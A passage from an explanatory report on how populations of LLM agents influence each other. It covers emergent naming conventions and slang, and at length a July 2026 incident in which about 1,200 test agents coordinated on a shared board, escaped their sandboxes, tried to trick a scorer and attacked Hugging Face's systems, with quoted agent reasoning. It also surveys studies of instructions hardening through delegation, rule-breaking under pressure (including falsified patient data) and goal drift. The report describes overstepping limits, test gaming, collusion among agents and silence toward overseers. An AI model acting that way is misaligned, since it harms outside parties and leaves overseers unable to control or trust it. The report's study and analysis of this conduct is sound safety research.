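p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.55

The first term covers agents that saw A twice, and the second covers agents that saw one of each. In a large group, the share rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round, 55% after two, 73% after ten, and 90% after 22. The model had the tilt toward A from the start, but the tilt appears only when an agent has seen mixed evidence, so a test with an empty history would miss it.

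Without the tilt toward A, chance would still eventually bring the whole group to one name, but that name would be A or B equally often. With the tilt, roughly 70% of groups of 10 and about 99% of groups of 50 settle on A. Larger groups settle on A more often because a run of chance choices for B is less likely to overcome the tilt.

A group can even reverse its members' individual preferences. Suppose single agents with no history pick A only 30% of the time, but still lean toward A after mixed evidence. Then A wins in about 40% of groups of 5 and well over 90% of groups of 50. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports the same range of effects in real models, where changing the number of agents could amplify a bias, create one, or reverse the preference individual agents showed. A safety test on one agent or a small team may therefore indicate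 the wrong preference for a large population.

This is a clear case of exchange amplifying a small leaning, but it differs from the simplest version of that view in two ways. The leaning is in how an agent responds to others, so it may not appear in anything the agent writes alone. The agents also end up agreeing on one option, which may be no more extreme than the other.

A convention isn't necessarily permanent. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* (Quadir), a summary of the 2025 study from City St George's, University of London, reports that these populations are prone to tipping points, as human societies are. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, also describes work in which minorities of agents influenced what the group settled on. An operator could test how stable an agreement is by adding a few agents that always choose the other option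 and seeing how many it takes to overturn it.

### Shared slang

In September 2026, the New York company Emergence AI reported that conventions of this kind had appeared in a much less controlled setting. Its simulations place agents in a shared world for days or weeks. *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes the first season, in which five worlds each had ten agents with the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and only the underlying model differed. The second season followed eight small populations.

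The agents invented expressions without being told to. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) gives examples from three developers' models. Agents running on Anthropic's models called an independent reviewer "cold hands" and used "name-first" to praise an agent that took personal responsibility for a statement. DeepSeek agents called a maker of tools for other programs a "forge-smith". Mistral agents repeated "the ledger remembers", a warning that past behaviour would count against an agent later. The phrase appeared more than 5,000 times.

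A shared phrase saves agents from explaining the same idea again, so each use makes the next more convenient. The process resembles the naming experiments, except that the agents also had work to do and could make up new terms as they went. This drift in vocabulary can happen without any change in the agents' opinions or in how much risk they take. It mainly causes problems for people trying to follow the conversation. Tech Times UK reports that the agents' phrasing grew harder to decipher as they talked. Someone who reads only the latest messages has missed the exchanges that gave the terms their meaning.

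Baronchelli points out that Emergence AI has not shown that the agents invented a whole new language or deliberately hid anything, so the article's headline goes too far in calling these expressions secret codes. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. Each world also ran only once, so the differences between the Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral agents could come from the models or from whichever phrase caught on first.

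## How about 1,200 agents escalated together in July 2026

In July 2026, a group of agents formed by accident inside OpenAI's testing systems. Agents that share slang or settle on one of two arbitrary names do little harm, but these agents had tools, days of working time and a strong reason to cheat. They got out of their isolated environments and into other computer systems, including Hugging Face's and some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an AI agent collective attacking without authorisation.

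About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the incident close to a pure case of copies of one model influencing each other. OpenAI calls the research model Internal Model 1, and Wijk and colleagues call it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things.

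Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked, so they could see how agents reacted to messages as well as what the agents did next.

### A request for help

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. One agent, later known as PHASEONE10841, concluded that its target was one of these. It had noticed other agents using the same internal software store, and at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July it left a message there asking for ideas.

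The message was a string of task labels and abbreviations that an outsider would struggle to follow, but other agents seemed to understand messages like it immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that instances of the same model with similar tasks already share much of the context. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by six hours the totals had risen to 76 agents and 1,953 messages. Agents that found the board often reacted with great excitement, and one began its reasoning with "OH MY GOD!"

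PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier. Copies of a model can evidently arrive at the same idea independently, which makes it harder to tell later which ideas spread through messages.

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted these by wording. Agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000, asked questions or made requests in 19,000, reported results in 6,700, and coordinated work in 3,800. Most of the rest were files and automatic logs.

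In the board's first hours, most messages were about solving tasks in the intended way, though working together already broke the rules. By 10 July, most were about tricking the automated scorer. This drift across the population doesn't prove that individual agents changed, because many agents joined in the meantime, and those with solvable tasks may have finished and left.

### A shared mistake

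The agents could have stopped within hours, when they found a general way to produce the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper and public code, which describe a second check on whether the agent got the flag by exploiting the intended weakness. They concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them, though OpenAI's version had no such check. According to OpenAI, many agents kept working to exploit Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag, even though this could not raise their scores.

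The mistake was reasonable, and it was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't return to the board and report its score. Agreement among hundreds of agents added little evidence, since nearly all of them ran on the same model and relied on the same sources.

The agents called the scorer "causal" because they thought it checked how an agent had obtained its flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the flag without earning it, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. This label also influenced decisions, because a poisoned agent expected to fail whatever it did and so had less to lose by risking its own run for the others. Agents used this argument to recruit volunteers.

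### Rules and collective projects

The agents also developed rules for working together. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, and VETO to block a proposal. Some files and jobs had an "owner", whose permission others were supposed to get. In one team, the agent that owned a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked at how another agent had handled a similar case, then announced a countdown to give others time to veto the plan. It then replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it.

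These rules didn't always work. One agent put a riskier plan to the board and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. Nobody replied in time, so the agent went ahead. Other agents complained that their HOLDs had been ignored.

One convention shows how hard it is to separate copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes an agent inspected it and explicitly copied the design. If investigators had only counted mailboxes, they might have attributed the whole pattern to copying.

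Some practices outlasted the agents that began them. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages to prove who they were. Nineteen agents sent 429 signed messages that day, though at least one agent followed a signed instruction without checking the signature. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages too.

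Before the attack, the agents worked mostly on collective projects to find a way of tricking the scorer that would help them all. A newer agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 took over that agent's notes and assigned much of this work. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that could end their own runs and whose results only other agents could use. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Wijk and colleagues saw no free-riding and very few explicit trades.

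This looks like a change of goal, from passing one's own test to helping the group. But OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, so finding other agents may have brought out an existing tendency. Helping the group could also serve an agent's own interest, because a trick that worked generally would help it pass too. The experiments that risked an agent's own run are better evidence of a change, though some of the agents that volunteered believed they had already failed.

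### How the attack spread

On 10 July, some agents were still requesting access to private datasets on Hugging Face. Early the next morning, one agent found a way in, and another confirmed that it worked and reported this on the board. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. By 16:00 UTC, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned it.

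The figure of over 90% refers to the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began. Some of them may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in total, so around 200 came from outside this group. Agents that discovered the board during the attack joined very quickly.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model identify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

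| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
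| To help other agents | 21 |

The model also labeled the main motive of about 60% of the agents as understanding or reaching the scorer, and that of about 30% as finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

Reasons connected with the task are far more common in the table than social ones, which seems to support the view that goals and pressure decide the direction. But the agents' idea of what the task required came partly from the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer may have got its belief about the scorer, and its hope of finding something there, from other agents' messages, and its reason would still be listed in the table as connected with the task.

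Wijk and colleagues give two reasons why the attack faded. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all the attack's main coordinators, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The agents had also found nothing through the attack that helped trick the scorer, and at least one leading agent seemed to lose interest for that reason. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. It is therefore unclear whether the escalation would have levelled off by itself.

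### How objections fared

The agents mostly knew they were breaking the rules. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended, and the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. This knowledge rarely stopped them. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

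The agent that put aside its qualms when another posted "GO" had first reasoned that its instructions covered only its assigned target, not Hugging Face. It then treated the post as permission, writing "GO authorization arrived!", but neither agent had the right to authorise an attack. Another agent obtained credentials for a cloud service, checked the board for a HOLD and found none. It reasoned that it could therefore explore what the credentials gave access to. Both agents used the group's rules to settle questions that their original instructions should have settled.

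A few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes others that called the activity unethical and withdrew, and says that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to.

In the clearest case of a successful objection, one agent vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. The agent that proposed the email had worried that it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), so it asked the board for consent or a veto, and it obeyed the veto. Judging by its handle, the agent that objected was the one that had found the way into Hugging Face, so it had apparently helped break into a company's systems but still objected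 to manipulating a person. The rules that let a GO override an agent's doubts also let another agent veto a plan.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did. According to the model that analysed these cases, some agents thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. Some raised concerns on the board instead. For example, one agent found a private key in some logs and called on the other agents to contain the leak.

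The investigators don't say how many agents refused. Fewer than 10% of the 533, at most about 53 agents, failed to join quickly, and some of those may have been busy or run out of time. An agent that looked at the board once and went back to its task might not be among the 533.

### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They answered seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all their data come from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They couldn't run Internal Model 1 themselves, because OpenAI had deactivated and restricted access to it after the incident.

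By the end, their records of the board were nearly complete. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. On their first two visits, they had relied on about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the activity related to the attack.

The investigators had so much text to read that they had to delegate much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol made errors that they sometimes took a long time to notice, and it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately. The counts of motives and objections are therefore less certain than the counts of messages.

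OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published quotations are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They say they stand by their conclusions and that OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where they note otherwise.

Critics said the team was too small, the period too short and the list of questions too narrow. Some said the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI controlled what the investigators could publish and could refuse them access after a future incident. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate. According to The Decoder, METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Such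 access would have allowed the most useful experiment here, which is to give the same model the same tasks without a board.

### Did the messages cause the escalation?

No such comparison exists, so the agents' shared training and impossible tasks may explain much of why so many of them joined. They might have been willing to attack Hugging Face without any encouragement.

Even then, the messages could have made a large difference by changing what agents were able to do without changing what they were willing to do. Suppose 1,200 agents are all willing to break into an outside system, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way. Working alone, about one of them will succeed. If that agent can post its method, hundreds may follow without becoming more reckless. In the actual incident, participation jumped just after one agent had found a way in and another had confirmed it, as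 this explanation predicts.

There is less evidence that messages made agents more willing. It comes mainly from cases in which agents expressed doubts and then continued because of a GO or because their peers were taking part. The investigators didn't count how many agents changed their minds for such reasons. The agent that wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" gave two reasons, and only the second depended on the board.

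OpenAI accidentally ran a partial test on 6 July, when it replaced the software that held a board where agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and so erased the board. Tests restarted on 7 July, and by the following night agents had created two new boards. Their tendency to seek out other agents therefore didn't depend on the old messages remaining. However, OpenAI had trained Internal Model 1 while the earlier board existed, and training had reinforced the use of such channels. Earlier exchanges may therefore have changed the weights of the instances that ran in July, which can't happen in a chain whose model is already fixed.

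*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly points out that knowing the agents met on the board doesn't explain how they first converged on it, and that several explanations fit. The paper also describes a separate episode on a public wiki, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made about 18,000 posts, some of them to exchange answers and ways around restrictions.

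What agents leave behind can also help agents on a different model. On 19 July, agents on another unreleased OpenAI model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain access to one of OpenAI's systems. This shows again that shared information gives agents new abilities, but it doesn't show that the information makes them more willing to misuse those abilities.

### Experiments since July

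*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) later recreated only the first step of the incident, in which agents that can't finish a task ask for help through a channel nobody assigned to them. Listing a shared message board in one line of the configuration was enough for agents to start coordinating there.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that agents contacted others much more often when their system prompt said they had been trained to collaborate effectively. This fits OpenAI's belief that training for teamwork contributed to the unauthorised communication, though telling a model about its training isn't the same as training it. Nearly all the agents in this reproduction tried to cheat, so messages from peers could hardly raise the rate. A test of peer influence needs a more serious act that only some agents would commit alone.

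*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison because it randomly varied a teammate's behavior. In 60 mixed teams, the other agents cheated 60.0% of the time when the teammate was silent, 65.0% when it was honest and 71.7% when it was deviant. If each condition had 60 agents, which would fit these percentages, only seven more agents cheated with a deviant teammate than with a silent one. A deviant peer also increased cheating in the main experiment.

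The peer had no effect on the three models that cheated most. It posted only after every agent had run its tests once, and it influenced models that were still deciding what to do at that point. Agents running on GPT never read the message, because they submitted their work as soon as their tests passed. The agents in July had days to read messages, and many could find no legitimate solution to submit, so peers had much more opportunity to influence them. The July agents also had less opportunity to complain to a person. In the experiment, agents that disapproved of a deviant peer rarely told it so, but some told the user in their final report.

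Messages can also restrain agents. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents received impossible tasks and a shared board, with no instructions about acceptable behaviour. In one exchange, an instance of Sol pointed out a contradiction in its task. An instance of Fable, an Anthropic model, checked the claim, told the others to respect the task's limits and reported the problem. Another agent confirmed it, and Google's Gemini closed the matter. Using different models may have made the agents better at checking each other, but the paper presents the exchange as a representative example, not a measured effect of mixing models.

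In a small experiment described in *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats gave five instances of GPT-5.6 a shared directory and told them to wait for work that never came. They still had a goal, because the prompt told them to live as long as possible on a limited budget of tokens, which they used up by writing. In one run, they first raced to claim tokens from a common pool, then began leaving notes and cooperating. In another, with smaller budgets and signed messages in a single file, they discovered they could take tokens from each other. One agent took 1,750 from another, and agents openly proposed joining forces to rob the rest.

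The two runs show that copies of a model don't always become loyal to each other once they can talk, but two runs aren't enough to tell which of the changes led to the thefts. The agents in July all stood to benefit from the same discovery, and they shared what they found, whereas in the token experiment one agent could survive longer at another's expense.

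## How pressure to succeed passes down chains of delegation

An agent can ignore a request from a peer on a message board, but it usually treats a delegated task as an order, so anything missing from the message matters more. An instruction *hardens* when agents passing it down the chain drop its reason and limits but keep its target and add urgency.

In this invented example, a shop owner gives an agent a goal, and the work passes through three more agents, each of which sees only the message addressed to it.

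| Step | Message |
|---|---|
| Owner to first agent | "Raise sales if customers are treated fairly. We depend on people coming back." |
| Hop 1 | "Raise warranty sales by 10% this quarter. Keep complaints low." |
| Hop 2 | "Your region needs 40 more warranties by Friday. The quarterly total depends on it." |
| Hop 3 | "Sell 40 warranties by Friday. Don't stop until you reach 40." |

By the third hop, only the quota remains. At the first hop, the sender drops the reason, because an agent can sell warranties without knowing it. The sender also replaces fairness with a low number of complaints, which is easier to check but misses customers who never notice a misleading claim. At the second hop, the sender divides the target among regions, which is easier to do with a number than with a limit, and sets an earlier deadline to leave time to add up the results.

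Each agent reasonably shortens the message it received, and none means to mislead anyone. But the last agent can't know that the owner would rather miss the target than treat a customer unfairly. It may still refuse to lie, because agents at every level share the same training against lying, so the limits most at risk are those specific to the job.

Copying every limit into every message would not fully solve the problem. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for controlling systems of agents, points out that a lower agent may lack the information needed to apply a limit, such as a client's tolerance for risk. It recommends checking each limit at the lowest level that has the information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the final action can carry valid credentials even when it no longer matches what the user authorised.

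### The coordinator and its recruiters

The best field evidence comes from the July 2026 incident. The agent that took over PHASEONE10841's notes became a coordinator, reasoning that it should delegate and "not own everything". Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be about 17% to 48%.

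Some of the coordinator's projects needed volunteers to risk their own runs. In one kind of experiment, an agent tried to bring down its own target program to see whether an easier version would replace it. If that failed, the agent had almost no chance of completing its task. The coordinator often appointed a long-running agent to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

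An agent called KAM1196A promised to run such an experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was already "poisoned" and that the result "saves hundreds", adding, "please honor commit". KAM1196A noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness favoured going ahead and concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". A different recruit still had a very large budget and worried about forfeiting its chance. After others urged it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

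Both agents hesitated, then agreed after receiving a message, which is good evidence that pressure from other agents affected their decisions. It is weaker evidence of hardening. The recruiters gave reasons, although these rested on the board's false belief about the scorer. The coordinator also kept its qualifications in at least one assignment. It asked for a search for links between Hugging Face's systems and the agents' tasks, but wrote that the two were probably separate and asked to hear about negative results too. Wijk and colleagues traced who received work from whom, but did not compare the wording of assignments at successive levels.

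Caution spread through the board as well. One volunteer tried to force a reset of its environment and never reported back, and within minutes other agents were telling everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent had invented a script that would send the board information about the scorer after the agent's run ended. The agent deleted its copy shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

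### Losing the limit and adding the urgency

Experiments can test the parts of hardening separately. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks, such as paying a claim on hold for a fraud review, that they could complete only by breaking a rule. The user had no authority to lift the rule. In one version the user stated the rule in the instruction, and in another the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to.

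Lee and colleagues also ran each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of standing instructions to complete the work, a sentence telling the agent not to stop until it was "fully done", and up to six automatic messages sending it back to work when it stopped early. The table gives the share of runs in which agents broke the rule.

| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
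|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Only in a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Leaving the rule out of the instruction added 27.5 percentage points, and pressure alone added 3.8. Together they added 38.9, more than the sum of their separate effects. The final message in the warranty example both omits the rule and adds pressure.

Few of these violations came from ignorance of the rule. Under pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. A judge model examined a smaller sample and found that in 87 of 98 cases the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often justified breaking a rule by citing the user's goal. A manager that leaves a limit out of its message because the worker can look it up therefore takes a large risk with some models. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of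 the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) has 40 scenarios, each in two versions that differ in how firmly the user states the target. Both versions keep the limits in the system prompt. The softer version might tell the agent that passing a check "indicates a good chance of acceptance", while the firmer one tells it that "we must ensure" a result. The wording of a target can easily change in this way in a single handoff between agents.

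The firmer wording raised the average rate of serious misconduct only modestly, from 29.2% to 33.5%, with each of the 12 models weighted equally. The rate rose in eight models, fell in three, and was zero under both wordings for Claude Opus 4.7. Differences between models were much larger, and Grok 4.20 had an overall rate of 62.8%. In one of the firmer scenarios, an agent running on Minimax-M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients, reasoning that those results might be data entry errors.

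Together, the two experiments suggest that losing a limit does more harm than sharpening a target. But both gave single agents instructions that people wrote, so they test the likely effects of hardening, not whether agents harden instructions themselves.

### Managers and workers compared with a single agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to real delegation. They compared teams of agents with a single agent running the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting projects based on cases in which US regulators had penalised companies, for example for discriminatory lending. In the other two, a project manager divided a programming job among coders.

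Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents achieved more of the business goal than single agents but behaved less ethically. On an ethics scale from 0 to 1, the consulting teams scored 0.48 lower. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

The transcripts contain much of what the invented example describes. Limits that the manager did not write into a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with a broad role raised concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. Some agents objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them. However, not all the consulting teams were strict hierarchies, and the size of the gap depended little on how Shen and colleagues arranged the agents.

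Dividing a job into small steps can also hide a harmful plan from the manager. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes 80 risky computer tasks in which GPT-5 directed a worker running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 blocked 5 of the tasks when it had to assign them in very small steps and 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once. Writing out a complete plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, made the danger easier to recognise.

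In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a single step of delegation between two instances of the same model. They gave six models 49 harmful requests under two conditions. In one, an instance answered alone. In the other, a manager received the request and could delegate it to a worker that saw only the manager's instruction. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 30.6% of requests when it answered alone. When it could delegate, its workers fully carried out their instructions on 77.6% of requests. For GPT-5, the figures were 22.5% and 36.7%.

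The comparison changed two things at once, because the manager's prompt also included performance pressure, such as a deadline. When Ying and colleagues removed this pressure, DeepSeek's rate fell to 46.9%, so the pressure accounted for about two-thirds of the rise. GPT-5's rate hardly changed, at 40.8%.

The measure also exaggerates the harm because it counts a worker that does everything the manager asked, even if the manager had already removed the harmful part. GPT-5's managers passed on a clearly harmful instruction in only 2% of tasks, so much of what their workers did may have been harmless. But when workers also had tools, those running on GPT-5 made malicious tool calls in 34.7% of tasks, although the managers had passed on clearly harmful instructions in only 10.2%.

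### Deference to the sender

A worker that doubted its instructions could investigate or ask. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested whether agents do so in simulated companies. In one simulation, an agent had to review the evidence after a colleague wrongly blamed a supplier for a failure. The agent publicly endorsed the false claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the agent. When the claim came from the vice-president, the agent also opened fewer of the records that would have revealed the mistake.

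A follow-up suggested that power over the reviewer mattered more than the title of vice-president. The power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the title lowered it by 8. With only 12 runs in each condition, either result could be due to chance.

In another simulation, agents delegated requests for confidential records to a specialist. The specialist could check the requester's permissions but never did in the 90 runs, and restricted information reached someone without permission in 70 of them.

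### Continuing work that has already drifted

An agent may also take over another's whole record instead of a short instruction. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a stock-trading simulation from *Technical Report* (2025), in which every agent had drifted from its goal under pressure. The system prompt told agents to maximise profit, while news and messages urged them to cut emissions. Agents could not do both. If an agent had invested its whole budget, its drift score was the share of the money in the wrong stocks.

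Almost all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps when they started afresh. Menon and colleagues then had them continue a 30-step record in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse over the next ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal, while some others recognised it but didn't fully act on it. When the models continued a longer record in which the goal changed partway through, many invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

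All the models in the first test continued the same drifted record, so the result may depend on that record's details. The result also shows movement away from profit, not growing pressure to achieve it. Another test is closer to delegation between copies. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched to the new goal.

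Giving the next agent the full record at a handover preserves limits that a summary might lose, but it may also pass on bad habits. The effect differed between stock trading and emergency room triage.

### When delegation adds a check

A second instance can also make a system safer. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully complied with 20.4% of harmful requests when working alone, but its workers fully carried out instructions in only 4.1% of tasks, mostly because managers refused to delegate. When workers had tools, the managers delegated more often, but the workers refused in 65.3% of tasks and never made a malicious tool call.

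Telling managers that they would be held responsible for their workers' actions cut the rate of full execution from 77.6% to 22.4% with DeepSeek, which was lower than DeepSeek's rate when working alone. With GPT-5, the same message raised the rate from 36.7% to 53.1%.

The harm that Shen and colleagues found in teams also varied by model and task. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and almost vanished in a sepsis treatment task. In a news recommendation task, teams and single agents improved, but the gap between them remained. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, most comparisons showed no gap.

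*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports that errors increased when a strong model delegated reading unreliable documents to a weaker model, but not when it delegated to a copy of itself. Delegation between copies therefore does not necessarily add factual errors. The experiment did not test whether the worker would break a rule to reach a target.

### Pressure at each hop

Researchers have shown that pressure affects what agents do, that teams can lose limits, and that a single delegation can increase harmful compliance. But nobody appears to have measured whether pressure grows with each delegation, for example whether a third manager makes an instruction more forceful than the second did.

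Ma and colleagues came closest to measuring how pressure passes down a chain of delegation, though they tracked a fact rather than an order. In 150 runs, agents passed along information about a customer's request for a discount. In one case, a finance manager was personally inclined to support the discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. The next agents left out the lack of approval, and the final email told the customer that the company had approved the discount.

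Across all runs, 2% of the initial summaries misstated whether someone had approved the discount. The figure rose to 29% in the customer records, then stayed between 22% and 25% in the sales forecasts, draft emails and final emails. Most of the errors entered at that one handover rather than building up gradually. Later steps caught 60 of 96 cases of wrong information before it reached the customer.

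Rule-breaking could also increase further down a chain because the work there is longer or more difficult. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents met fewer of their requirements when tasks became longer or tools became unreliable, even when nobody urged them to hurry. To isolate the effect of hardening, researchers could take the instruction from each level of a chain, give each version to fresh workers with the same task and tools, and compare how often the workers break the original limits.

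## How drift across turns and hops is measured

A chain can drift in its wording, its manner, its stated opinions or its actions. These don't always change together, so a study that tracks only one can miss drift in the others. Two studies of the same model can also seem to disagree because they measured different kinds of drift.

### Distances between embeddings

Researchers can compare any two texts by the distance between their embeddings, without deciding beforehand what kind of change to look for. *SPASM* (2026) uses this distance to measure drift in agents playing invented people. It asks each agent a few questions before the conversation, such as what motivates it at this stage of life, and repeats them later. Drift at a given turn is the cosine distance between the new answer and the original one, which is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The area under the curve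 of these distances summarizes drift over the whole conversation. An agent that drifts early and then returns to its original answers can have the same area as one that drifts slowly and never returns, so the area is hard to interpret without the curve.

Embedding distances show how much a text has changed, but not whether the change matters. Texts on the same topic also tend to have similar embeddings, whatever they say about it. Ko and Geiping therefore subtract each topic's average embedding before comparing models. Even with this correction, the embeddings of Grok's debates became similar while the stated positions remained different.

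To test whether each model has an end region of its own, they use a *basin separation score*:

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the spread of model A's end points, measured as their average squared distance from their centre. The quantity d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an end point of A and an end point of B, where B is the other model for which this average is smallest.

Suppose the end points lie on a line and A's conversations end at 0 and 2, so their centre is 1 and their spread is 1. If B's conversations end at 6 and 8, the four squared distances between the models are 36, 64, 16 and 36, and A's score is their average, 38. If B's conversations also end at 0 and 2, the squared distances are 0, 4, 4 and 0, and A's score is 2, even though the two models are indistinguishable.

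d² equals A's spread plus B's spread plus the squared distance between the two centres. Only the last of these reflects separation, so a score can exceed 1 without any separation, although Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of it. The highest score, 4.08 for Gemini Flash, consists of 1 for its own spread, 1.99 for the spread of its nearest rival and 1.09 for the squared distance between the centres. That distance contributes only 0.31 to the lowest score, 1.50 for Nemotron. Dividing the squared distance between the centres by A's spread would give a clearer measure.

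Their *partner pull* measures how far one model draws another toward its own end region. Let s_A be the point where A ends up when it talks to a copy of itself, s_B the same for B, and m the point where A ends up when it talks to B. The pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

The pull is the fraction of the way from s_A to s_B that A has moved. If s_A is at (0, 0), s_B at (10, 0) and m at (4, 3), the pull is 0.4. A has also moved 3 units sideways, or 0.3 of the distance between the models. The average pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano.

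The average sideways movement was 0.82, but most of it was ordinary variation between topics. Ko and Geiping still got 0.75 when they replaced m with the point where A's conversation with itself had ended on a different topic.

Chance can also produce a pull without any influence, because the same conversation supplies both A's starting position and one end of the line. If that conversation happened to end somewhere unusual, A's next conversation will probably end somewhere more typical, which will often be closer to B. Using separate conversations for the two purposes would remove this bias. Partner pull is also of little use for copies with the same prompt, since s_A and s_B then differ only by chance.

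### Judges and questionnaires

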